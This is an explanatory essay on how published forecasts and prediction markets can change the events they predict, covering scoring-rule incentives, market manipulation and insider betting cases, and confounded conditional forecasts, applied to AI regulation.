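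In a starker example from Perdomo, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and just above 50% is calibrated but has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. A forecaster who always says 0% makes the chance 1% and has an average squared error of only 0.01. Perdomo takes this as a reason to doubt that calibration should be the goal when forecasts change outcomes.

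His method also needs many similar forecasts and a response rule that stays the same while the forecaster learns. Halving the error takes about four times as many cases. Monthly questions about AI incidents might meet these requirements, if governments did not change their policies in the meantime. The method does not help with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

Regulators have a more basic problem with the fixed point of 43%. Like any all-things-considered forecast, it doesn't show the two figures they need to compare, here 60% and 20%. A forecast of 43% would also be correct if the chance were 43% whatever anyone did. Regulators would need to act urgently if the figures were 60% and 20%, but in the other case no action would be called for, or at least a different kind.

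The forecast also understates how much the danger has changed. Suppose a new model raises the chance without action from 60% to 90%, while full action would still bring it down to 20%. The fixed point, and so the published forecast, rises by only 10 points, from 43% to 53%, because the regulators' stronger response offsets most of the 30-point increase.

Regulators may not want a forecast to come true. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give those pupils extra help, intending to prove the predictions wrong. The schools need to know which pupils would drop out without help and which of those would graduate with it.

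### How scoring can reward exaggeration

Proper scoring rules take for granted that the forecaster can't influence the event, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) finds stated explicitly in a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Most work on scoring still relies on it. When it fails, the forecaster's expected Brier score becomes

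(*p* − *R*(*p*))² + *R*(*p*)(1 − *R*(*p*))

The first part measures how far the published number is from the resulting chance. The second part measures how unpredictable the event is, and is 0.25 for a 50% chance, 0.09 for a 10% or 90% chance, and zero for a certainty. A weather forecaster has no control over the second part, but a forecaster whose words affect the outcome can lower it by pushing the event towards certainty, and it can be worth publishing a slightly wrong number to do so. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning* what will happen under present conditions.

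Chan calculates the distortion when the chance of an event moves towards the expert's forecast. Suppose the chance is 70% and moves a quarter of the way towards the forecast. An honest expert would publish 70%, and the chance would stay there. Under Chan's formula, however, the expert gets a better expected Brier score by publishing 80%. The chance then rises to 72.5%, so the forecast is wrong by 7.5 points, but the event becomes more predictable, which improves the expected score by more than the error worsens it. If the chance starts at 30%, the expert does best by publishing 20%.

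The direction of the distortion depends on how people react, so a reader who doesn't know how they react can't tell which way to correct the forecast. Chan also considers events that become less predictable after a confident forecast, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. In such cases, experts do better by moving their forecasts towards 50%.

In the running example with a proportional response, the distortion is small. The forecaster gets the best score by publishing 44.4%, which results in a chance of 42.2%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a limit that explains why. For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting chance is at most

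*s* × |*p* − 0.5|

where *s* is the largest change in the chance that a one-point change in the forecast can cause. The running example has a fairly large *s*, 0.4, but the forecast is close to 50%, so there is little to gain from pushing.

The limit is much less reassuring for rare disasters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI failure is 2.2% if the published forecast is zero, and each percentage point added to the forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by a tenth of a point. The correct forecast is 2%. But a forecaster who wants the best Brier score should publish 6%, because the extra precautions lower the chance to 1.6%. The forecast would then be almost four times the actual chance, even though it has only a weak effect on the outcome.

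In that case the exaggeration does some good, since it makes the catastrophe less likely. But it would do harm if the precautions were costly, or if officials found out and began to discount every warning. A self-fulfilling forecast has no such benefit. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, the forecaster gets the best Brier score by announcing that a run is certain. The announcement makes a run about 95% likely, and it scores better than any of the three honest forecasts.

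Every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem, not just Brier's. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for each such rule there are situations in which only one forecast would be correct, but the forecaster scores better by publishing a different one.

They also show that special scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to a fixed point, if the question has only two possible answers and the forecast's influence has a known limit. But an organiser using these rules might have to offer millions of dollars for accuracy around 67% and a few cents for accuracy around 50%. For questions with three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

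Chan suggests paying experts a flat fee and penalising them if an audit finds that they misreported. If the expected penalty grows with the size of the lie, experts do best by reporting honestly. But the auditor needs some idea of what the honest forecast would have been. The auditor may be able to work this out if an expert wrote 2% in private notes and then published 6%. This is harder if the expert never wrote down the lower figure, since 6% could easily be a sincere estimate of a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

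Another remedy is to limit each forecaster's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues find that in a prediction market where every trader has little weight, the price settles close to a fixed point, because no trader gains much by trying to steer the outcome. Large tournaments may have the same advantage when organisers publish only the combined forecast, although a few famous forecasters could still move opinion. Organisers can also ask for conditional forecasts of what will happen under each response, the approach in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

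### What regulators can learn from a market price

A market free of steering still leaves regulators to work out what its price means. Imagine that traders know whether this year's AI models are safe or dangerous, and the regulators don't. The chance of a major incident is as follows:

| | Regulators do nothing | Regulators act |
|---|---|---|
| Models are safe | 20% | 5% |
| Models are dangerous | 60% | 20% |

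Action is expensive, so the regulators want to act only if the models are dangerous. If traders expect them to do that, the price will be 20% whether the models are safe or dangerous. A price of 20% may mean that the models are safe, or that they are dangerous and the regulators will step in.

Suppose the regulators rely on the price and do nothing when it is 20%, because they treat that as a sign of safety. If the models are dangerous and the regulators do nothing, the chance of an incident is 60%, so traders buy until the price reaches 60%. The regulators then realise that the models are dangerous and prepare to act. Traders foresee this and sell until the price is back at 20%, at which point the regulators again do nothing. No price would satisfy both traders and regulators.

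If regulators treat 20% as a sign of danger, the problem shifts to the case where the models are safe. Action would then cut the chance, and so the price, to 5%. But regulators would infer from a price of 5% that the models were safe and call off the action, and the price would return to 20%.

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, analyse this problem for company shares. In one of their examples, a board of directors uses the share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive. A middling price may mean that the chief executive is adequate, or that he is bad and investors expect the board to dismiss him. They prove that if the decision-maker's own information is poor enough, no consistent price exists. They expect trading to break down in practice under some conditions, because dealers who kept quoting prices would lose money.

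Their main result is that decision-makers need good information of their own to make use of a market. In the AI example, a price of 20% is consistent with an underlying danger of either 20% or 60%. If regulators can run tests that estimate the danger with an error of less than 20 points, they can tell which level is the true one and act if it is 60%. Governments therefore can't save money by replacing their AI testers with a prediction market, even if the traders know more than the testers do.

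Moderately good information can allow several consistent outcomes, some of them bad. If investors expect a board to intervene too readily, share prices for adequate and bad companies move closer together. The board then finds it harder to tell them apart, and does intervene too readily. When regulators watch debt prices instead of share prices, they can err towards intervening too little.

Some evidence of this effect comes from banking. Bond and colleagues cite a study which found that the price of a weak bank's debt rose when examiners gave the bank an unexpectedly poor rating. Presumably investors expected the examiners to step in and improve the bank. Other studies they cite found only a weak link between a bank's risk and the price of its debt when government support was likely. A regulator who used those prices to measure danger would have been reassured, because the prices reflected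 the intervention investors expected.

One remedy Bond and colleagues consider is for regulators to publish their own findings before trading starts. This removes the bad outcomes when the findings are moderately accurate, but doesn't help when their accuracy is poor. Publishing might also backfire, since banks could give less access to examiners who publish everything. AI laboratories might react the same way to outside testers.

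Adding a second market works better in theory. Traders would bet on whether the regulators will act, as well as on whether there will be an incident. When the incident market stands at 20%, an action market near 0% means the models are safe, while one near 100% means they are dangerous and the regulators should do what the traders expect. In the theoretical model, this works however little the regulators know. But outsiders must be able to verify the action, so it could be a ban or a licence condition but not a private telephone call from an official to a laboratory.

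The model also assumes that traders know the underlying danger perfectly. That is a strong assumption for company shares and a far stronger one for frontier AI, where the best-informed people work for the laboratories. Bond and colleagues use it to show that even a perfectly informed market can't help regulators unless they have other information. With badly informed traders, a second market would separate the expected response from the danger, but the estimate of the danger could still be wrong.

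Regulators can escape the contradiction by announcing a rule and sticking to it, but the rule will sometimes require them to act against their own judgement. In the AI example, they could promise to do nothing at a price of 20%, and at 24% to let a lottery decide, with a nine-in-ten chance of action. If the models are dangerous, the chance of an incident is then 60% minus nine tenths of 40 points, or 24%, which matches the price. That price also differs from the price for safe models, so everyone can tell whether the models are dangerous. But one time in ten the regulators would have to stand by while knowing that the chance of an incident was 60%. Bond and colleagues prove that any regulator who commits to a rule based only on the price will have to depart from its own best judgement over some range of conditions, and that this range is at least as wide as the effect of the intervention.

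Central banks faced the same problem when economists proposed that they set interest rates using private forecasts of inflation. If a bank always changed rates until forecasters expected 2% inflation, forecasters who trusted it would predict 2% whatever had happened to the economy, and the bank could no longer learn from them whether to raise or lower rates. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, show that strict targeting of forecasts is typically inconsistent with any equilibrium, and that policies close to it are likely to work badly. Looser rules based on forecasts are especially prone to allow many equilibria, so nobody can tell which one the economy will reach. Bernanke and Woodford accept that private forecasts may contain useful information, but conclude that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

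*Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) finds that in some cases a government should commit to limit its reliance on market prices, because heavy reliance can reduce the information that traders put into them. For example, a trader who discovers that an AI model is dangerous might buy at 20%, expecting the price to reach 60%. If regulators remove the danger as soon as the price starts to rise, the trader earns nothing for the discovery and may not bother to look next time.

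For similar reasons, Bond and Goldstein find that governments should sometimes disclose less about certain things, whereas disclosure was always helpful in the earlier model. That model assumed that the market already had all of traders' information, so disclosure could only help regulators interpret the price. If traders need an incentive to bring their information to the market, a government also has to consider how its announcements affect that incentive. Much of the relevant information about AI is still inside the laboratories, so the effect on traders' incentives seems at least as important as helping regulators interpret the price.

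## What do real tournaments and prediction markets show?

The documented cases offer far clearer evidence that people game forecasts and bet on inside knowledge than that forecasts change events. There is especially little evidence that a tournament or market has led a government to act, partly because such an effect would be hard to observe.

### Forecasters who settle their own question

Metaculus has tried *self-resolving questions* for disputes that interest many people but are hard to turn into a question with clear resolution criteria. The forecasters' own predictions determine how these questions resolve, and the hope is that the predictions will converge on the truth as more information comes out. But forecasters can score well just by predicting the final consensus, even if that consensus is wrong.

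Metaculus' *Self resolving question methods* suggests a way to reduce this risk. Forecasters would first predict without seeing the community prediction, then see it and revise. A final community prediction of 98% or more would resolve the question as true, and one of 2% or less as false. Anything in between would go to a panel of three people, who would all have to agree. Even when forecasters had converged, there would be about a 10% chance that the panel decided instead.

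That random check, though small, could stop a consensus from lasting when forecasters privately doubt the claim. Suppose the community prediction has reached 98%, but forecasters think there is only a 50% chance that the panel would endorse the claim. Leaving aside split panels, which void the question, the chance of it resolving as true is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. Each forecaster then does best by moving down to 95%, and once enough of them do so, the panel decides the question. Without the check, a consensus of 98% could last whatever forecasters thought of the claim, but with it, the consensus can last only if they see at least an 80% chance that the panel would agree.

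There is little public evidence of how often people have manipulated these questions. A reader commenting on *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, an online collection of cases, mentions at least one instance on Metaculus, but not which question it was, who manipulated it or whether the answer changed. Users seem to have disliked the format. In *What will be the sentiment of Metaculus users*, the user isinlor (2020) asked how Metaculus users would feel about self-resolving questions at the end of 2022. The 45 forecasters collectively predicted −0.43, and the result was −0.77.

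There is better evidence of an attack on Replication Markets, a project that asked people to predict whether published scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Repeating a study takes a long time, so the project also paid early prizes for survey answers, which it scored against its best estimate based on everyone's answers. This made the survey a potential *Keynesian beauty contest*, in which people win by guessing what others will say.

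In the eighth round, the team found that about a third of the surveys came from a coordinated attack. Charles Twardy, a member of the team, wrote that the attack would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, though less than the team had feared. He had first-hand knowledge, but also a reason to play down the damage. The team had planned to use the survey results as opening prices in its market, but used a simple statistical model instead, which kept the false answers out of those prices.

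The attackers couldn't affect whether the studies would replicate, so the harm was limited to the forecasts and the prize money. Forecasters in a tournament on long-term AI risk would face the same temptation if it paid them before anyone knew the answer.

### Fake polls and a threatened reporter

In July 2017, an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan by 30% to 26%. The pollster's website had appeared only eight days before the poll supposedly began. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes at length from an investigation by the news site FiveThirtyEight. On PredictIt, an American political betting site, a share that would pay $1 if Stabenow won fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 the day after the poll came out, and closed at 70. A trader who knew the poll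 was coming and timed the trades perfectly could have made 15 cents a share.

The poll very probably caused the fall, since the market had by far its busiest day of the year. It is less clear whether anyone deliberately profited from it. Michael McDonald, a political scientist who shared chat messages from the poll's self-described creator, thought the main aim was to fool journalists and profit came second. Kid Rock shared the poll and soon after said he would take a "hard look" at running. This is some evidence that the poll affected the race itself, but he may already have been considering a campaign.

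The fake poll could mislead traders but not settle the bet, which depended on votes. Bettors have more to gain by changing the report that decides whether they win. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a war correspondent for the *Times of Israel*, wrote in a short post that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Jerusalem and hurt nobody. He didn't know that people were betting on this on Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets. Under the bet's terms, an intercepted missile did not count as a strike, and "no" would win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours.

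*A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), a *Washington Post* report in the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, describes what followed. Strangers asked Fabian to say that the explosion came from debris of an intercepted missile. One, who claimed to have $900,000 at stake, threatened him and his family and offered him money. Fabian considered giving in because the detail seemed unimportant, but he went to the police and published the story. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

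This is strong evidence that a market can create pressure on a source, because *Post* reporters saw the messages. The pressure failed in this case, but a reporter who quietly changed a sentence would be much harder to detect, so the known cases may understate how often such pressure succeeds.

About $200,000 was at stake when the day ended, and people bet another $7 million while users argued over the result, so almost all the money came in after the missile had landed. Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of a particular cryptocurrency, so late bettors were predicting the vote. Nechepurenko (2026) notes in *Price as Focal Point* that a price on such a platform mixes the chance of the event with expectations about how voters will rule. Casual readers can't tell how much of the price reflects each.

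Questions about AI incidents also rely on sources that people could pressure. For example, a multimillion-dollar market on the AI Incident Database's yearly total would give strangers a reason to lobby, bribe or threaten the person who compiles half of its reports.

### Bets by people who know the answer

Several cases from 2025 and 2026 involve people who knew the outcome of a bet in advance, or who allegedly did.

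| Subject of the bets | Who placed them | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of an OpenAI model by 13 December 2025 | Four anonymous accounts | More than $13,000 in profit | Suspicion only |
| Not disclosed | An OpenAI employee | Not disclosed | Fired |
| Google's most-searched person of 2025, and related questions | A Google security engineer, prosecutors say | About $1.2 million in profit | Charged, and seeking dismissal |
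| The capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro | A US soldier, prosecutors say | About $400,000 in profit | Charged, and pleaded not guilty |
| Videos by the YouTube star MrBeast | A video editor at his company | About $4,000 traded | Fired |

The four accounts in the first case bet in the days before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Information reported suspicions that such accounts belonged to people with private information, but a well-informed outsider could have made the same bets. OpenAI later fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or trades, so there is no public evidence linking the employee to the four accounts.

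The Google case is better documented, though the charges are still allegations. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, states that Michele Spagnuolo risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 after looking at confidential data. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) reports that he correctly bet that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person when the market odds were close to zero. Google replied that he had used a tool open to all its employees, so many other people could have placed the same bet. In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

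Prosecutors say the soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, helped plan and carry out the raid on Maduro. In the MrBeast case, Fortune (2026) reported that the betting site Kalshi had flagged the editor's "near-perfect" record. Like the others, these two are accused of using what they knew to bet, rather than of changing an outcome to win a bet.

Insiders can make a market more accurate, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted them for this reason. A government might welcome prices that revealed what a laboratory was hiding, but prices can also reveal the government's own secrets. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* cites the group's earlier finding that more than half of large bets on military and defence events at 35 cents or less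 won. If the prices had been right, at most about 35% should have won. The new analysis found that professional traders seem to copy the traders most likely to be insiders, which may spread the leaked information further.

This is a problem for the second market that Bond and colleagues suggested, on whether regulators will act, because the regulators' own staff would know the most about the answer. If staff traded on a planned surprise inspection of a laboratory, the market price could reveal it.

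Some AI bets depend on a decision by the company they are about. The Information reported that bettors on Kalshi and Polymarket saw an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce within the next year that it had built artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's staff could profit from such a bet by influencing the decision, as well as by knowing about it in advance.

Outsiders may also be able to change the outcome of some AI bets. Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI model use the rankings of Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In a simulation of the site, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that an attacker could shift the rankings with roughly a thousand votes if the site had no protection against bots. One bettor claimed online to have rigged votes on Arena itself for profit,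 but this remains unproven. Arena's operators replied that they have defences against such rigging.

### Forecasts that change behaviour

Most of the evidence on whether a published probability changes behaviour comes from elections. In October 2016, prominent forecasts gave Hillary Clinton an 84% to 90% chance of winning. One theory is that some of her supporters stayed at home because they thought she was sure to win. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tested parts of this theory in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). In one experiment, people who saw a candidate's chance of winning were more certain of the result than people who saw only the expected share of the vote. In another, participants in a game where voting cost money voted less often when the forecast was lopsided.

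These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the 2016 result, because the researchers controlled which forecast people saw. But a game with a small fee leaves out habit, duty and party loyalty, so it can't show how many votes a forecast changes in a real election.

The 2016 election also provides a rare account of a senior official acting on an expected outcome. Days before the vote, James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress in a letter that he had reopened an investigation into Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that his assumption that she would win was a factor in sending it. That assumption could have come from polls, news coverage or colleagues, so his admission doesn't show that any particular forecast influenced him.

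Nechepurenko argues that markets influence politicians, donors and journalists more than voters. For example, after Joe Biden's poor debate performance in June 2024, Polymarket's estimate of the chance he would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% within roughly a day. Donors and party leaders may have reacted to that estimate, but they had also watched the debate.

To predict which price movements people will act on, Nechepurenko multiplies three quantities:

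credibility = persistence × agreement × breadth

Persistence is the variance of price changes over 30 minutes divided by six times the variance over 5 minutes. It is above 1 if small movements tend to build on each other, and below 1 if they tend to reverse. Agreement is close to 1 when nearly all trades go in the same direction. Breadth is close to 1 when no small group of traders dominates.

| Event in 2024 | Immediate change in Trump's price | Change after four hours | Estimated credibility |
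|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential debate | +11 points | +2 points | 0.15 |
| Attempted assassination of Trump | +11 points | +11 points | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −4 points | −2 points | 0.22 |

By this measure, the assassination attempt should have influenced donors and politicians much more than the debate did, even though both first moved the price by the same amount. But the estimates partly rest on assumptions. Nechepurenko had no direct figures for breadth and assumed a moderate value for all three events, and judged agreement qualitatively. The paper also gives no score above which people should start to react, and doesn't measure whether donors or politicians behaved differently after the events. Nechepurenko accepts that the size of any effect is still unknown.

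The accuracy figures it collects are a more concrete warning. In an analysis of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle, PredictIt did better than chance on 93% of its markets, Kalshi on 78%, and Polymarket, the most widely cited of the three, on 67%. The platforms differed in many ways, so this doesn't show why Polymarket did worse, and other researchers using a different test found that prediction markets beat statistical models. But officials can't assume that the most widely quoted forecast is the best one available.

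### Have governments reacted?

Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, says that Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact". He now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of its rivals. He gives one example of a forecast changing someone's behaviour. In February 2020 he learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded.

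He found no sign that hospitals or public health agencies had adopted Kalshi's COVID-19 markets, which opened in 2021. These markets attracted only about $8,000 each on average, and some were badly wrong. One gave a 3% chance that Germany would pass a certain number of cases, a week before the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed that number. A health agency may have been right to ignore these markets.

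Forecasts from outside tournaments and markets have had clearer effects. For example, the 2014 projection of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases helped to prompt an international response. The US Defense Department's Policy Analysis Market might have tested whether officials would use market prices, but the department cancelled it in 2003 after critics called it a "terrorism futures market".

Published AI scenarios have at least reached senior officials. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research. His remark shows that he paid attention to the scenario, but it isn't evidence that he changed any policy because of it.

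It is hard to tell whether officials are reacting to a forecast, because they and forecasters follow the same news. If the forecast probability of new AI rules had jumped after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and officials had then acted, the break-in alone could have caused both. Officials also rarely say which forecast influenced them, and they may have read it in a private briefing.

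To isolate a forecast's effect on policymakers, researchers would need the forecast to change while the danger stayed the same. Delphi Analytica's poll came close to this by accident, because it moved PredictIt's price without changing what voters thought. But the politicians who reacted had seen the poll as well as the price. In a cleaner test, tournament organizers would send a ministry their forecasts for a randomly chosen half of the tournament's questions, then compare what the ministry did about each half. Until someone runs a test like this, the lack of visible reactions is only weak evidence that forecasts have no influence.

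### What changes when nobody is paid

Governments often get their forecasts from expert panels that pay nothing for accuracy. These panels largely avoid threats like those Fabian received, because nobody stands to lose $900,000 on the answer. They also give insiders no winnings to collect. But the MrBeast editor traded only about $4,000, so even modest prizes for accuracy might tempt insiders to exploit what they know.

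Other problems don't depend on money. Experts who are scored on how closely they agree with one another have a reason to guess the consensus, even when only their reputation is at stake. People who want a particular policy might feed a panel false data for the same reason others might fake a poll. If a forecast changes behaviour because people trust it, an official panel could have more influence than a market.

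Unpaid panels are also worse than prediction markets at getting inside information. A lab employee who knows that a model has failed a safety test can profit by betting on that knowledge, but gains nothing by telling a panel and may lose their job for it.

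## When does a conditional forecast show what a policy would do?

A conditional forecast shows what a policy would do only if a government's decision to adopt the policy reveals nothing new about the danger. That is rarely true of AI policy, because governments tend to regulate when they are worried, and they often know things that forecasters don't. So a correct conditional forecast can make a helpful law look harmful.

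### One forecast for each response

The usual remedy for self-defeating forecasts is to forecast the outcome separately for each possible response. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends this for catastrophic risks, including those from AI. An expert could publish one probability of disaster if governments do nothing, as a warning, and another if they regulate strictly. The essay suggests that climate scientists hesitate to publish forecasts that allow for new policies because such forecasts might calm the fears that produce those policies. Separate forecasts would let them account for new policies and still give the warning. These forecasts would also have shown that Ana and Ben, whose single forecasts were 40% and 16%, agreed about the technology and disagreed only about governments.

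In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij work out when this remedy succeeds. They begin with the *prophet's dilemma*, in which any forecast is wrong. In their simplified Covid example, policymakers order social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. The outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it, so no single number is correct, as with the regulators who acted only at 50%.

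Suppose the forecaster says that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Policymakers choose distancing, and no outbreak follows. The forecast changed what they did, but both of its statements are still true.

This works because the outcome is *forecast-invariant*, meaning that once we know the response, the forecast makes no further difference:

P(outcome | response, forecast) = P(outcome | response)

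For this to hold, the forecast must normally affect the outcome only through the response. If a forecast of AI cyberattacks leads hospitals to improve their defences even when the government does nothing, then the chance of harm under "no government action" still depends on the forecast. Boeken and his co-authors prove that whenever a forecast can affect the outcome other than through the response, there are possible situations in which no conditional forecast is correct. The response and the outcome also must not share a hidden cause, a requirement that matters a great deal for policy.

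The paper concedes that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. A prominent forecast of an AI catastrophe could influence investors, engineers and rival laboratories as well as legislators. The question could count all their reactions as part of the response, but each combination of reactions would then need a separate forecast.

Another option is to forecast only a short time ahead. Researchers who predicted Covid cases in Germany and Poland did this, expecting new public health measures to have little effect on the figures so soon. The same approach could work for next month's count of AI incidents, but a forecast that short gives officials little time to prepare.

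### Why forecasters may still misreport

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, an ordinary accuracy score can reward a false one. Boeken and his co-authors show this with an example adapted from earlier work on decision markets. In an AI version with the same numbers, a regulator can require one of two safety programmes for AI agents. Programme A has a 50% chance of preventing every serious incident this year, and programme B has a 25% chance. The regulator picks whichever has the higher forecast.

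| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Regulator picks | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected pay under a repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 0.25 | $45.00 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 0.19 | $21.25 |
| 90% | 25% | A | 0.41 | $41.80 |

An honest forecaster gets an expected Brier score of 0.25. If she falsely gives A only a 20% chance, the regulator picks B, whose result is easier to predict, and her expected score improves to 0.19. The regulator never tries A, so nobody catches the lie. Her forecast for B was accurate, so her record looks good even though she led the regulator to the worse programme.

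Under other decision rules, the forecast for the chosen programme can also be false. Suppose the regulator picks B only if the forecast for A is at most 40% and the forecast for B is at least 40%. The forecaster then does better by reporting 40% for both, which gives her an expected score of 0.21. The paper proves that ordinary proper scoring rules can't prevent this in general, even when the outcome is forecast-invariant.

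One fix is to pay the forecaster mainly for a good outcome. In the last column of the table, she receives $100 if the chosen programme works, minus $20 times her Brier score. She now loses more than she gains by understating A's chance of success. Without the accuracy penalty, she would earn the same for saying 50% or 90%, since either figure leads the regulator to choose A. The penalty makes 50% her best answer. The most she can gain from accuracy must be less than $25, because the programmes' chances of success differ by 25 percentage points and she therefore loses $25 on average if the regulator picks the wrong one.

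This fix requires a regulator who always follows the forecast, and some idea in advance of how much the options differ. It also requires agreement on what counts as a good outcome, which legislators deciding how to regulate AI are unlikely to have. And it gives the forecaster no reason to be precise about the rejected programme, as long as her figure for it is low enough.

The other repair is to remove the advantage of predictable outcomes. If organisers can observe several cases under the same policy, they can estimate the forecast's squared error alone, without the part of the Brier score that reflects how unpredictable the event is:

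(observed rate − forecast)² − observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ (number of cases − 1)

Suppose a forecaster gives each licensed AI system a 30% chance of a serious incident, and four out of ten have one. The squared gap between the forecast and the observed rate is 0.01, and subtracting the correction of about 0.027 gives an estimated squared error of about −0.017. A true squared error can't be negative, but the estimates average out to the true value over many batches. An honest forecast has an expected score of zero whether the question is easy or hard, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering officials towards an easier one.

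The correction needs at least two cases under each policy that officials use. A regulator that licenses dozens of systems a year could provide enough cases, but a country that passes one national AI law could not.

### A correct forecast that misleads

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, uses vitamin D to show how conditional probabilities can mislead. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. They also tend to be richer and thinner, and are less likely to smoke. In randomised trials, where chance decided who took the vitamin, it seemed to reduce deaths only a little. A life insurer can use the 56% figure, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether to buy supplements.

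Forecasts about policies have the same problem. The *causal effect* of a policy is how much adopting it changes the chance of an outcome, not counting what we learn from the fact that a government adopted it. Statisticians write P(harm | licensing) for the chance of harm given that a government has adopted licensing, and P(harm | do(licensing)) for the chance of harm if somebody imposes licensing regardless of the circumstances.

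Suppose there is a 30% chance that the next generation of AI models is highly dangerous. The government has better information than outside forecasters, and will require licences with 80% probability if the danger is high and 10% if it is low. Without licensing, the chance of serious harm is 40% if the danger is high and 5% if it is low. Licensing halves both. In 1,000 such situations, we would expect:

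| Danger | Policy | Situations | Chance of harm | Situations with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Licensing | 240 | 20% | 48 |
| High | No licensing | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| Low | Licensing | 70 | 2.5% | 1.75 |
| Low | No licensing | 630 | 5% | 31.5 |

Licensing would halve the risk of harm across the 1,000 situations, from 15.5% if the government never adopted it to 7.75% if it always did. But the correct conditional forecasts make licensing look as if it doubles the risk. The government adopts licensing in 310 situations, and harm follows in about 50 of them, or 16%. In the 690 situations without licensing, harm follows in about 56, or 8%.

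The forecasts differ in the wrong direction because a government's decision to adopt licensing is evidence that the models are dangerous. The chance that they are highly dangerous starts at 30%, then rises to 77% if the government adopts licensing and falls to 9% if it declines. An insurer that hears the law has passed should raise its estimate of harm to 16%, but a legislator deciding how to vote should ignore the comparison between 16% and 8%.

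The example also shows why hidden causes can undermine forecast-invariance. Suppose that, when the danger is low, an alarming forecast raises the chance that the government requires licensing from 10% to 60%. Licensing is now weaker evidence of danger, so the chance of harm given licensing falls from 16% to about 9%. Licensing works exactly as well as before, but publishing the alarming forecast has changed the correct conditional forecast.

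Forecasts conditional on different decisions can differ even when the decision has no effect on the outcome. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagines a US election whose winner makes no difference to whether North Korea launches a nuclear attack. The chance of an attack is 2/7 whichever candidate somebody puts into office. But whether the North Korean leader stays in power is related both to who wins and to the risk of an attack, so the chance is 1/3 given that one candidate wins and 1/4 given that the other does. The prices of bets that count only if a particular candidate wins have the same bias.

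Forecasting sites do not always make this distinction clear. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) invited users to make two forecasts of an event, one if another event happens and one if it doesn't. It suggested some pairs in which one event causes the other and some in which a single factor causes both. It said the format was a step towards measuring the impact of policy decisions. But both kinds of pair look the same, so a policymaker can't tell from the forecasts alone how much of the difference between them a policy would cause.

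### Removing the bias, and what it costs

One cure is to make the forecast conditional on the level of danger as well as on the policy. In the licensing example, forecasters would give four figures: 20% and 40% for high danger, and 2.5% and 5% for low danger. Within each pair, licensing clearly halves the risk. To get a single figure for imposed licensing, an analyst then weights the results by the overall chance of each level of danger:

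0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2.5% = 7.75%

It is hard to identify every factor that influences both the policy and the harm. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* points out that experts may disagree about which factors to include, or change their minds while the questions are open. It also points out that the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of factors. With five yes-or-no factors and two possible policies, forecasters would face 64 questions, only one of which would count.

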